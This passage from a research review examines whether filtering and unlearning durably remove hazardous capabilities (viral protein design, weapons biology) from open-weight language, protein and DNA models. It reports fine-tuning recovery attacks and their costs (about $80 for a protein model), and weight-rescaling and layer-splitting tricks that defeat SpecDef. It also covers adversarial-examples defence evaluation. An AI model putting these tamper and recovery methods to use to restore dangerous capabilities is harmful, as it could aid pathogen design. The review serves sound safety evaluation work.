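The 33% is the most sensible estimate of how much of the measured knowledge disappeared, because it accounts for guessing. But it doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. That model scored less than nine points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. Authors should therefore report both scores, the fall in points and the relative cut. Chen and colleagues give the two scores in their introduction, but their summary gives the large percentage without the small change in points.

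The percentage is also less certain than it looks. If the margins are independent standard errors, the true cut could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The percentage also depends on what a model with none of the relevant knowledge would score. If that score were 28% instead of 25%, the same 2.9-point drop would be a 51% cut.

By Anthropic's formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the above-chance score by 50% on multiple-choice questions and by 84% on questions without answer options. Question format can therefore make a large difference to the reported result for a single filter. Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance* used different models and data, so these figures do not show which filter was better.

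Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter. A large model, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the most accurate on their labelled documents. Filtering had lowered the trained model's score on weapons questions, but when they added the prompted model as a second check, filtering slightly raised the score. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed this. They suspect that the labelled documents, which other models had written, were too unlike real training data.

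They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their results support a claim about a lower test score but don't estimate how much effort it would take to recover the capability.

### Effects that grow with model size

Chen and colleagues give their main result for only one "medium" model size, so it doesn't show whether the filter would have a larger or smaller effect in a larger model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studies this question using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small have too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers filtered out medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They compared discarding whole documents with hiding only the tokens that a classifier had marked as medical.

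Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios are on a different scale from Anthropic's 33%. Text prediction improves slowly as computing grows, so a moderate loss of skill produces a very large ratio. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

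Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text as the model treated with RMU, but the model with whole-document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. In this test, whole-document filtering, the ordinary kind, was barely more durable than unlearning, a much less favourable result for filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

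### Protein models and an 80-dollar recovery

In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues) measured the resources needed to fully recover the removed capabilities. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and SecureBio. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from words. For instance, biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The concern is that someone could use them to help design a dangerous virus.

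The researchers trained 23 models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a popular open-weight model family. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full dataset had about 49.5 million protein sequences. The widest of four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data). The next widest removed only the viral proteins (0.9%), and the narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1%).

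#### What the filters took away

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The drop in performance on viral proteins was greater for larger models. To test predictions about mutations, the researchers measured the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory experiments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

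The average covers large differences between viruses. Among the families with enough data to measure, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost skill at predicting viral proteins. They were also the only family with a clear loss on mutations. The unfiltered models had been best at this family, so performance on it had the most room to fall. A developer could truthfully report that filtering had reduced performance on viral proteins even if performance on a particular virus of concern had hardly changed.

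#### What it cost to undo them

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had left out. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, which they could check only because they had trained both. The table gives the compute and price of recovery for models trained with the widest filter, on the group of viral proteins where performance recovered most slowly. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the prices assume $4 an hour for an H100, a common type of AI chip.

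| Parameters | Computing for full recovery | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The models regained the ability to predict the effects of mutations sooner, at a cost of roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain.

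An attacker could recover part of the lost ability without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. It still trailed an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

The researchers excluded the work of finding suitable sequences from the prices, which they consider reasonable because most of the data is public. They trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, which may have made the filters look weaker than they would after full training. They conclude that filtering selectively reduces a capability but is not durable against someone with the data and a modest budget.

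### Evo 2's missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that its weights, code and training data are all public. Its developers filtered the training data to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to ensure that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025).

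The New York Times (2026) reported that aim as an outcome, writing that Evo "can't generate genomes of viruses that could threaten humans". According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, the model produced only random DNA when prompted for such viruses. This is evidence only about prompting, but people who download Evo 2 can also retrain it.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a seven-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. The first copy was slightly better than the control at predicting the genomes of 12 human viruses that were not in either copy's training data, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first copy also gained a weak ability to predict which mutations would help a virus outside its training data evade antibodies.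 It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that restored more of the missing capability. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single H100, the model predicted the genomes of an unseen viral species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data, provided the fine-tuning data included closely related species. With more distant relatives, the improvement was much smaller or absent. In another test, 29 H100-hours of computing raised the correlation between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained with viral data.

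Both teams could show that fine-tuning restored some ability. But because neither had a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, they couldn't measure how much ability the filtering had removed or how far the fine-tuned model still was from full recovery.

### Why the language models seemed more durable

*Deep Ignorance* reads as a success for filtering and the ESM-2 study as a failure, yet the attackers spent similar amounts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step run against the filtered language model costs about $50. A common rule allows six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes

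6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 13 exaFLOPs. The largest protein model needed slightly more than that, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, for its slowest recovery. If the protein researchers had stopped after 305 million tokens, as the language-model attack did, they would have found that model still behind its twin at predicting some viral proteins. Their cost range implies that it had not caught up even after 790 million.

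The conclusions differ partly because the two teams used different standards. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with defences that fail within a few hundred steps, and filtering did far better. The protein researchers compared the price of recovery with what an attacker could afford, and $80 is very little. The attack on the language model ended at 10,000 steps with the defence still holding, so the effort needed to recover the lost performance is unknown, although Maiwald and colleagues give it as 10,000 steps.

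The language models may still be harder to retrain, but the possible reasons are conjecture. One is the amount of data the attacker gave back. The protein researchers returned every viral sequence their filter had removed. The attack on the language models used 24,453 papers, whereas the strong filter had removed about 35 million web pages, many of them irrelevant. A language model may need training on several statements of a fact before it can answer questions about it. Suitable text would also be harder for a real attacker to obtain than viral sequences, which are mostly public.

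The choice of test may also matter. The protein researchers trained their models to predict viral proteins and mostly tested that same skill, while the language models were trained on papers but tested on answering questions. Rathi and Radford's result fits this explanation, since they tested text prediction and found document filtering hardly more durable than unlearning. The mutation results fit it less well, because the ability tested there returned sooner even though the fine-tuning did not train it directly.

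It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on protein prediction. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount, but neither team tested this explanation.

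### Frontier-scale models

The largest of these paired models has 6.9 billion parameters, and its unfiltered version answered only 43% of the harder-to-guess biology questions correctly. A frontier model knows far more and reasons much better, so it might work out missing facts from textbooks and neighbouring subjects, which a weak model cannot do. The ignorance of a small filtered model is therefore poor evidence that a large one would stay ignorant. Trends towards stronger effects in larger models suggest that filtering might still work at scale, but they end at 1.8 billion parameters for text and 3 billion for proteins.

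Filtering is also harder on frontier datasets, because a filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents may leave few copies of a fact in a small dataset but many in a very large one. The closest public evidence from a major developer is discouraging, since OpenAI detected no substantial effect from halving the biology data for gpt-oss.

*Deep Ignorance* also used models without chat training and did not test them as agents that search the web and use software. Chat training and agentic use are both standard in frontier products, and filtering alone offered no protection when the models had access to documents, which web search provides.

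None of these experiments tried to filter out cyberattack skills. Much dangerous biology appears in a fairly distinct body of text, but finding and exploiting software flaws draws on ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking skill is not clearly either of these, so a developer cannot assume that the biology results apply to it.

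A frontier developer that cannot afford to train a second version of its best model without the filter could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes, one with the same filter and one without. It could then publish how the capability gap within each pair changes with model size, and how much training it takes to restore the capability at each size. These results would support a forecast for the best model, which the developer could check by trying to train the capability back into that model.

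## What theory says a removal claim can guarantee

Relearning tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried, so only a mathematical proof could guarantee that every attack within some budget will fail. Two 2026 papers led by Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University examine what such a proof could be based on. Their findings are mostly negative, but they help explain why relearning tests give such different results.

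### Recovery time and certificates

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, the later of the two papers (October 2026), starts by defining recovery time. An attack protocol fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into weight updates), the size of the steps and how the attacker samples the data. The loss measures how badly the model does on the attacker's data. Recovery time is the first update at which the loss, averaged over the randomness in the attack, falls to a chosen threshold ε:

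τ(θ; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which the average loss of θ_*t* is at most ε

Here θ is the released weights, *A* is the attack and θ_*t* is the weights after *t* updates. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from the released model. It is a number *B* such that *B* ≤ τ(θ; *A*) for every attack *A* in a stated family. If the family contains a single attack, the certificate covers only that attack. A certificate of one update is uninformative, because any model that has not already reached the threshold needs at least one update to reach it.

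*B* also has an upper limit. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. A certificate can therefore guarantee at most that recovering an ability takes as many resources as building it from scratch.

### Same information, different speed

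One obvious way to calculate *B* is from the amount of dangerous information left in the model. If none is left, the attacker has to put all of it back, which should take some time. The standard measure is mutual information, which Deeb and Roger use in their strict definition of removal. The mutual information between a model's weights and the result of a fair coin toss is one bit if the weights reveal the result with certainty, and zero if they give no clue to it.

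Two models can behave identically and hold the same information but train at different speeds because their weights differ. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both multiply the input by one, and anyone can convert one pair into the other, so neither holds more information. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product *ab* by an amount proportional to *a*² + *b*². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so a small step with the same data and learning rate changes the second model's behavior about 32 times as much.

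The same trick works on transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer calculates which earlier words matter to the current one by multiplying "query" numbers by "key" numbers. Someone who has the weights can multiply all the query weights by a factor α and divide all the key weights by α without changing any of these products. This takes one pass through those weights and no data or training.

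A certificate based only on information has to give all these versions the same *B*, so *B* cannot exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest. An attacker who can rescale the weights can start from a version that retrains faster. This does not yet rule out a useful certificate, because every version of a model with no dangerous information might be slow to retrain.

### A model with one number

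The October paper includes a model simple enough to work through by hand. Its single weight, θ, starts at zero, and its output is always θ. The secret is *Y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The training data is one example with the answer *Y* and *T* − 1 harmless examples with the answer 0. Each training step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current example's answer.

If the secret example comes at position *i*, counting from zero, that step sets θ to η*Y*. Every later harmless example shrinks θ by a factor of 1 − η, so the final weight is

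θ = η(1 − η)^(*T* − *i* − 1) · *Y*

The sign of θ always gives away *Y*, so the weight holds exactly one bit about the secret whatever the order of training.

Suppose there are ten examples and η is 0.5. If the secret comes last, θ ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, θ ends at about 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker then fine-tunes on the secret example, moving θ a tenth of the way towards *Y* at each step, until the loss ½(θ − *Y*)² is at most 0.01. This takes 12 steps if the secret came last and 19 if it came first. A model trained without the secret starts at exactly zero, contains no information about it, and also needs 19 steps. The model trained on the secret first is therefore just as slow to retrain, even though it still contains all the information.

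The researchers also trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a fixed block of training on one task placed at different points in a longer run, then measured how quickly they could retrain the model on that task. Recovery was generally faster when the block came later. They did not measure how much information the model held in each case, so only the one-number model shows that recovery time can change while the information stays the same.

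### No information, recovered in one step

A model with no dangerous information can still be quick to retrain. The researchers show this with another tiny model. The input *X* is +1 or −1, the right answer is *X*, and the model outputs *a*·*X*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about the right answer. But the loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 sets *a* to 1 and the model gets every answer right.

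Perfect data filtering can produce the same model if a separate weight handles the useful task. A certificate therefore cannot guarantee more than one update if it is based only on what the weights reveal about the harmful data, or only on what the output reveals about the answer.

This is an extreme case because the input already contains the answer, the model lacks only the connection to its output, and the step size is exactly right. A large model trained on filtered data may be in a similar but less extreme position if it already knows most of the ordinary biology that a hazardous task requires. The example cannot show how common that is. The researchers say that their result limits what information removal can certify, but that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down.

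Two equally complete removals can also differ in how easily training reverses them. If the output is *a*·*b*·*X*, setting the weights (*a*, *b*) to (0, 1) or (0, 0) gives an output of zero. Gradient descent recovers the first model in one step but never changes the second model's weights. The second removal still offers little protection, because an attacker could set *b* to 1 by hand and then train the model like the first.

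### The rescaling test on Deep Ignorance

The researchers then applied query-key rescaling to two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, the one with no filter and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, with four questions per update, using plain gradient descent and one learning rate. They held out 100 questions for testing and ran each version three times, changing the order of the training questions each time.

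| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled (α = 8) | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled (α = 1/24) | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, which are the better measure, it closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The remaining six points could be real or due to chance, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

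The researchers say in their introduction that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but they later write that their conclusion "concerns these runs and budget". The evidence supports only the later statement.

One reason is that they used a different attack. The original trained the model on biology papers for about 10,000 steps, while theirs used 1,172 multiple-choice questions, each only once. Training on questions can teach a model the benchmark's quirks. The October test also included the easily guessed questions that the original team had dropped.

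The choice of comparisons is a more serious problem. The researchers made the filtered model faster and the unfiltered model slower, but did not report trying to make the unfiltered model faster. By their own argument, they should compare the fastest version of each model. If rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reopen.

The slowed model's result is also hard to interpret. In the original study, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of questions before any fine-tuning. If it started near that score here, 293 training updates made it worse at the held-out questions, which looks more like the result of a badly tuned attack than a slow one. By the paper's formula, setting α to 1/24 effectively multiplies the step size by 576 for the query weights and divides it by 576 for the key weights, which might well damage the model. An attacker who noticed this would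 lower the learning rate or reverse the rescaling.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers unlearned two news topics from a very small model, BERT-Tiny, and found that rescaling cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. They allowed the attacker three learning rates, but both versions recovered fastest at the highest, so an even higher rate might have sped up the original without rescaling. This comparison also rests on a single run.

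Still, the October results are a good reason to distrust any single durability figure, including those in *Deep Ignorance*. The earlier paper by Rosati and colleagues supports this without rescaling. At one learning rate, the strongly filtered model reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 steps, but at a rate three times higher it passed 60% in about 126 steps. The *Deep Ignorance* team do not appear to have published a reply to the October paper, but they had already acknowledged that their tests give only a lower bound on how badly the models could behave and that other attacks would probably work better.

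Other researchers still treat filtering as more durable than unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps, repeated regularly throughout pretraining, that make the model worse at medical text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they found for each model, which makes this a fairer measurement than many. It is still a measurement rather than a guarantee, and some of the twentyfold gain could come from how the weights are scaled, which an attacker might be able to change.

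### Slowing down training on purpose

If rescaling can speed up an attack, a developer might use a similar method to slow one down, which Rosati and colleagues call convergence-rate control. Their theory concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Where the slope changes quickly, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse. For plain gradient descent, the safe step size is about 1/*L*, where *L* bounds the curvature. A developer who makes *L* large enough forces the attacker to take steps too small to have any effect at the computer's numerical precision.

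SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of some layers by a factor α. Singular values are the factors by which a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef also inserts an extra layer that cancels the added stretching, so the model's outputs stay the same but the curvature of the loss rises. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

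In one test, the researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already undergone ELM unlearning. With α at 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model at all five learning rates before it regained its biology score. Three curvature-aware optimisers also failed once α was high enough. Scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. However, SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, and the freedom to fine-tune is a large part of why people want open-weight models.

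The mathematical promise is narrower than these results might suggest. For Nesterov's method, a fast form of gradient descent, the classical theory for convex problems (those with a single bowl-shaped valley) gives the number of steps as

√(2*L*·*d*² / ε) − 1

where *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Raising *L* a hundredfold therefore raises this number about tenfold. But the formula gives a number of steps that is enough in the worst case. A certificate needs a number that every attack must exceed. The formula helps explain why high curvature slows training, but it does not certify how long a particular attack will take.

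#### How an attacker undoes it

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can merge SpecDef's extra layers back into their neighbours. They also prove a more general limit. Under their assumptions about the network, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can then split each layer into *k* layers that share the stretching. This reduces the largest singular value from *M* to the *k*-th root of *M*, for example from one million to 100 when *k* is three.

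This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because an attacker can overcome a large increase in *M* by adding only a few layers. When the researchers defended a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to overcome an α of 100,000, two were enough for a million, and three for a billion. Recovery then took between 30 and 130 steps, compared with 80 for the undefended model.

Defending every layer increased the computing resources the attack needed. For a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times larger to overcome an α of 100,000 and ten times larger to overcome an α of 10 million. In the largest case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. That is a small obstacle for a model this size, but a tenfold increase in size would matter much more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

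The researchers conclude that convergence-rate control can be useful when nobody is trying to defeat it, for instance to stop a company from accidentally removing safeguards during routine fine-tuning. They rule it out as a defence against a capable attacker. Their proof does not cover defences that work differently, and they suggest investigating encryption and hardware that checks what software it is running.

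### What a guarantee has to state

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, define a removal claim by its worst case. The model's score on the unwanted capability must stay below a threshold after any attack within a set budget, in every question format considered, and at the numerical precision people use to run the model. The loss of useful abilities must also stay below a limit. None of the methods they tested on harmless stand-ins, such as geography facts and programming in Perl, met these requirements.

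An author who reports a guarantee should state at least the following assumptions:

- What counts as recovery, including the test, the threshold and the question format. In some of Proud and Fram's experiments with RMU, models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of facts, but still identified every right answer when asked to judge each candidate with a yes or no.
- Which attacks the guarantee covers, including the attacker's data, the weights they train, the optimiser and the range of learning rates. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the choice of optimiser mattered more than the learning rate, and three of the five optimiser settings were too weak to count as attacks at all.
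- Whether the attacker may rescale, merge or add layers before training, and how the guarantee counts the cost. A bound on the number of updates says little about money if the attacker can make each update do more.
- Whether the bound holds for every released model and every run of the attack, on average, or with a stated probability.
- The numerical precision. In one very gentle attack on a model that had unlearned Perl, 82% of the recovered ability disappeared when Proud and Fram ran the model at 16-bit precision. Attacks with higher learning rates kept almost all of their gains, so rounding is not a defence.
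- How useful the attacker's model must remain. Rosati and colleagues count an attack that wrecks the model as a success for the defender, which is reasonable only if the attacker cannot go back to the original weights and try again more carefully.
- The mathematical conditions behind the proof, such as convexity or a limit on curvature, and any evidence that the released model meets them throughout the attack. Conditions that hold at release can fail after a few updates.

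## How adversarial-examples research learned to test defences

Without a proof that covers every attack, the credibility of a removal claim depends on how hard people have tried to break it. Researchers who study adversarial examples have faced this problem for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. For instance, a classifier may label an altered picture of a cat as guacamole, even though a person still sees a cat.

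Suppose a classifier *C* correctly gives an image *x* the label *y*. An adversarial example is a second image *x*′ such that

distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε and *C*(*x*′) ≠ *y*

Researchers often measure the distance as the largest change to any single pixel and set the limit, ε, to 8/255 of the brightness range. That is about 3%, which is hard to see.

Attackers usually find such images with gradients, as in training, but they change the image instead of the weights. The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

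A defence works only if no image within the limit fools the model. Nobody can check every image, so when an attack finds nothing, either no such image exists or the attack was too weak to find it. Developers of defences have usually assumed that none exists, but later tests have often found one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later research showed to be ineffective.

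### Three rounds of retesting

#### Ten detectors

Early defences tried to make models label altered images correctly. When that proved difficult, researchers built detectors to spot and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it worked but did not have the trained version, and one who knew everything about it.

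Six of the ten defences were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defences, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

In one case, developers took a model that recognises the ten handwritten digits and trained it to put altered images in an eleventh category. The model caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner altered without trying to evade this detection. When they did try to evade it, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

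#### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, without offering a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the images that fool the model.

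Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of ten levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack how to change the image. The model still misclassifies the same nearby images. Other defences resized the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Some ran the image through a computation so long that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

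Athalye and colleagues overcame these obstacles by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, averaging over many random choices, or rewriting the problem in different variables. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The table shows how often some of the defended models still labelled images correctly under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy in the retest |
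|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which rounds pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The developers of random resizing had considered an attack that accounted for many more random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The thermometer encoding team missed a warning sign in their own published results. Images designed to fool a different model reduced their model's accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with less information about the model should not do better, so the direct attack was probably faulty.

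Adversarial training still worked when Athalye and colleagues retested it. In this method, the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The best-known version kept 47% accuracy in the retest, and the team could not disprove the claims made for it. Adding thermometer encoding to it lowered that figure.

SpecDef, a capability-removal method, closely resembles the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated by changing variables. It makes retraining fail by distorting the gradients an attacker would follow, and attackers can defeat it by restructuring the layers. The first version of TAR, which disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack, also seems to have obstructed the test more than it removed the capability.

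#### Thirteen defences whose developers had tried to break them

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that developers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all in 2020. To see whether the better tests had led to better defences, they selected thirteen recent ones from leading conferences. They broke all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below what the developers had reported. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

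The retests needed no new techniques, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised their attack for a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have missed the images that fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem was how the developers tested. Any removal claim that rests on the developer's own adaptive test may be wrong for the same reason.

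### The norms and their counterparts in capability removal

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist for authors and reviewers based on the recurring mistakes. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet every item, and a useless defence could still meet them all.

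#### A stated threat model

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, a claim is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to keep 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031 of the brightness range. Anyone trying to refute that claim must stay within the same limits. A comparable claim about capability removal would state whether the attacker has the weights, what data and computing they can use, and what score counts as recovery.

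The threat model should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them, as with an encryption key. The topics covered by a training-data filter do not meet the first condition, because a developer cannot change them after releasing an open-weight model. The developer may still have good reason to keep the filter's details private, but the removal claim should hold even if they leak.

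#### Adaptive attacks by the authors

Under the checklist, authors should think of every attack that might defeat their defence and show that each one fails. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings for other defences. For a model with filtered training data, the obvious adaptive attack is to retrain it on the kind of text the filter removed. OpenAI did not test this attack on gpt-oss.

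#### Success plotted against effort

Authors should plot how often the attack succeeds as the permitted change to the image grows. They should also double the number of attack steps and check that the result stays the same, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues applied this check to fine-tuning in their 72 runs.

The two fields measure an attacker's effort differently, though. Image research limits how much the attacker can change the image, and does not count the computing an attack needs as protection. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Every removal claim would fail by that standard, because an attacker with unlimited computing can train a model from scratch. Removal claims therefore have to rely on the amount of computing an attack needs, a measure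 that image researchers rejected. This makes the curve more important, and it should continue until the capability returns, which the one in *Deep Ignorance* does not.

#### Sanity checks

Several items on the checklist test whether the attack itself works. Most of them have a natural equivalent for relearning tests.

| Check on an image attack | Equivalent for a relearning test |
|---|---|
| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | With enough data and training, the capability returns |
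| A larger permitted change never lowers the success rate | A larger retraining budget never lowers the best score |
| Full access works at least as well as queries alone | Retraining recovers at least as much as prompting does |
| The attack breaks a defence already known to be weak | The same retraining restores a model treated with RMU |
| The paper reports accuracy on unaltered images | The paper reports general ability before and after treatment |

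If one of the first four checks fails, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure against the new defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The rescaled, unfiltered model in the October 2026 test may have failed the second check, since it seems to have become worse at the held-out questions during retraining.

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to run several attacks on each image and count the defence as broken for that image if any of them succeeds. This item too transfers badly, because on multiple-choice questions lucky guesses would count as recovered knowledge, as they probably did in REBEL's search for prompts. It is safer to choose the strongest attack using one set of questions and report its score on another.

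#### Released code and weights

Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them, because only four of the nine teams had published complete code. The code for the thirteen defences in the 2020 study was public or available on request. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the exact trained model used in the paper, since results for a different model may not match.

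Published code can still become unusable. *AutoAdvExBench* identified 211 papers with suitable defences and public code, but the researchers could run the code from only 46 after spending a few hours on each. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Testing a claim of capability removal requires the treated model and ideally the untreated version, which are riskier to publish than an image classifier.

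#### Public leaderboards

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of image defences. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, including some that do not need gradients. The ranking covers more than 120 models, and over 80 are available through a shared software library. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

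*TamperBench* (2026), the nearest equivalent for open-weight language models, tests 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. It describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, with papers using different attacks, threat models and measures. A common test makes results comparable, but a fixed set of attacks, like AutoAttack, can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. A model's ranking therefore supports a removal claim only if someone has also tried attacks designed for the safety intervention it received.

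Leaderboards can also prompt arguments about whether the standard attack is realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that, at the usual setting, AutoAttack changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors. Detecting such an attack is the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's three tests, and passing it had already proved to be weak evidence of robustness.

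### Whether the norms worked

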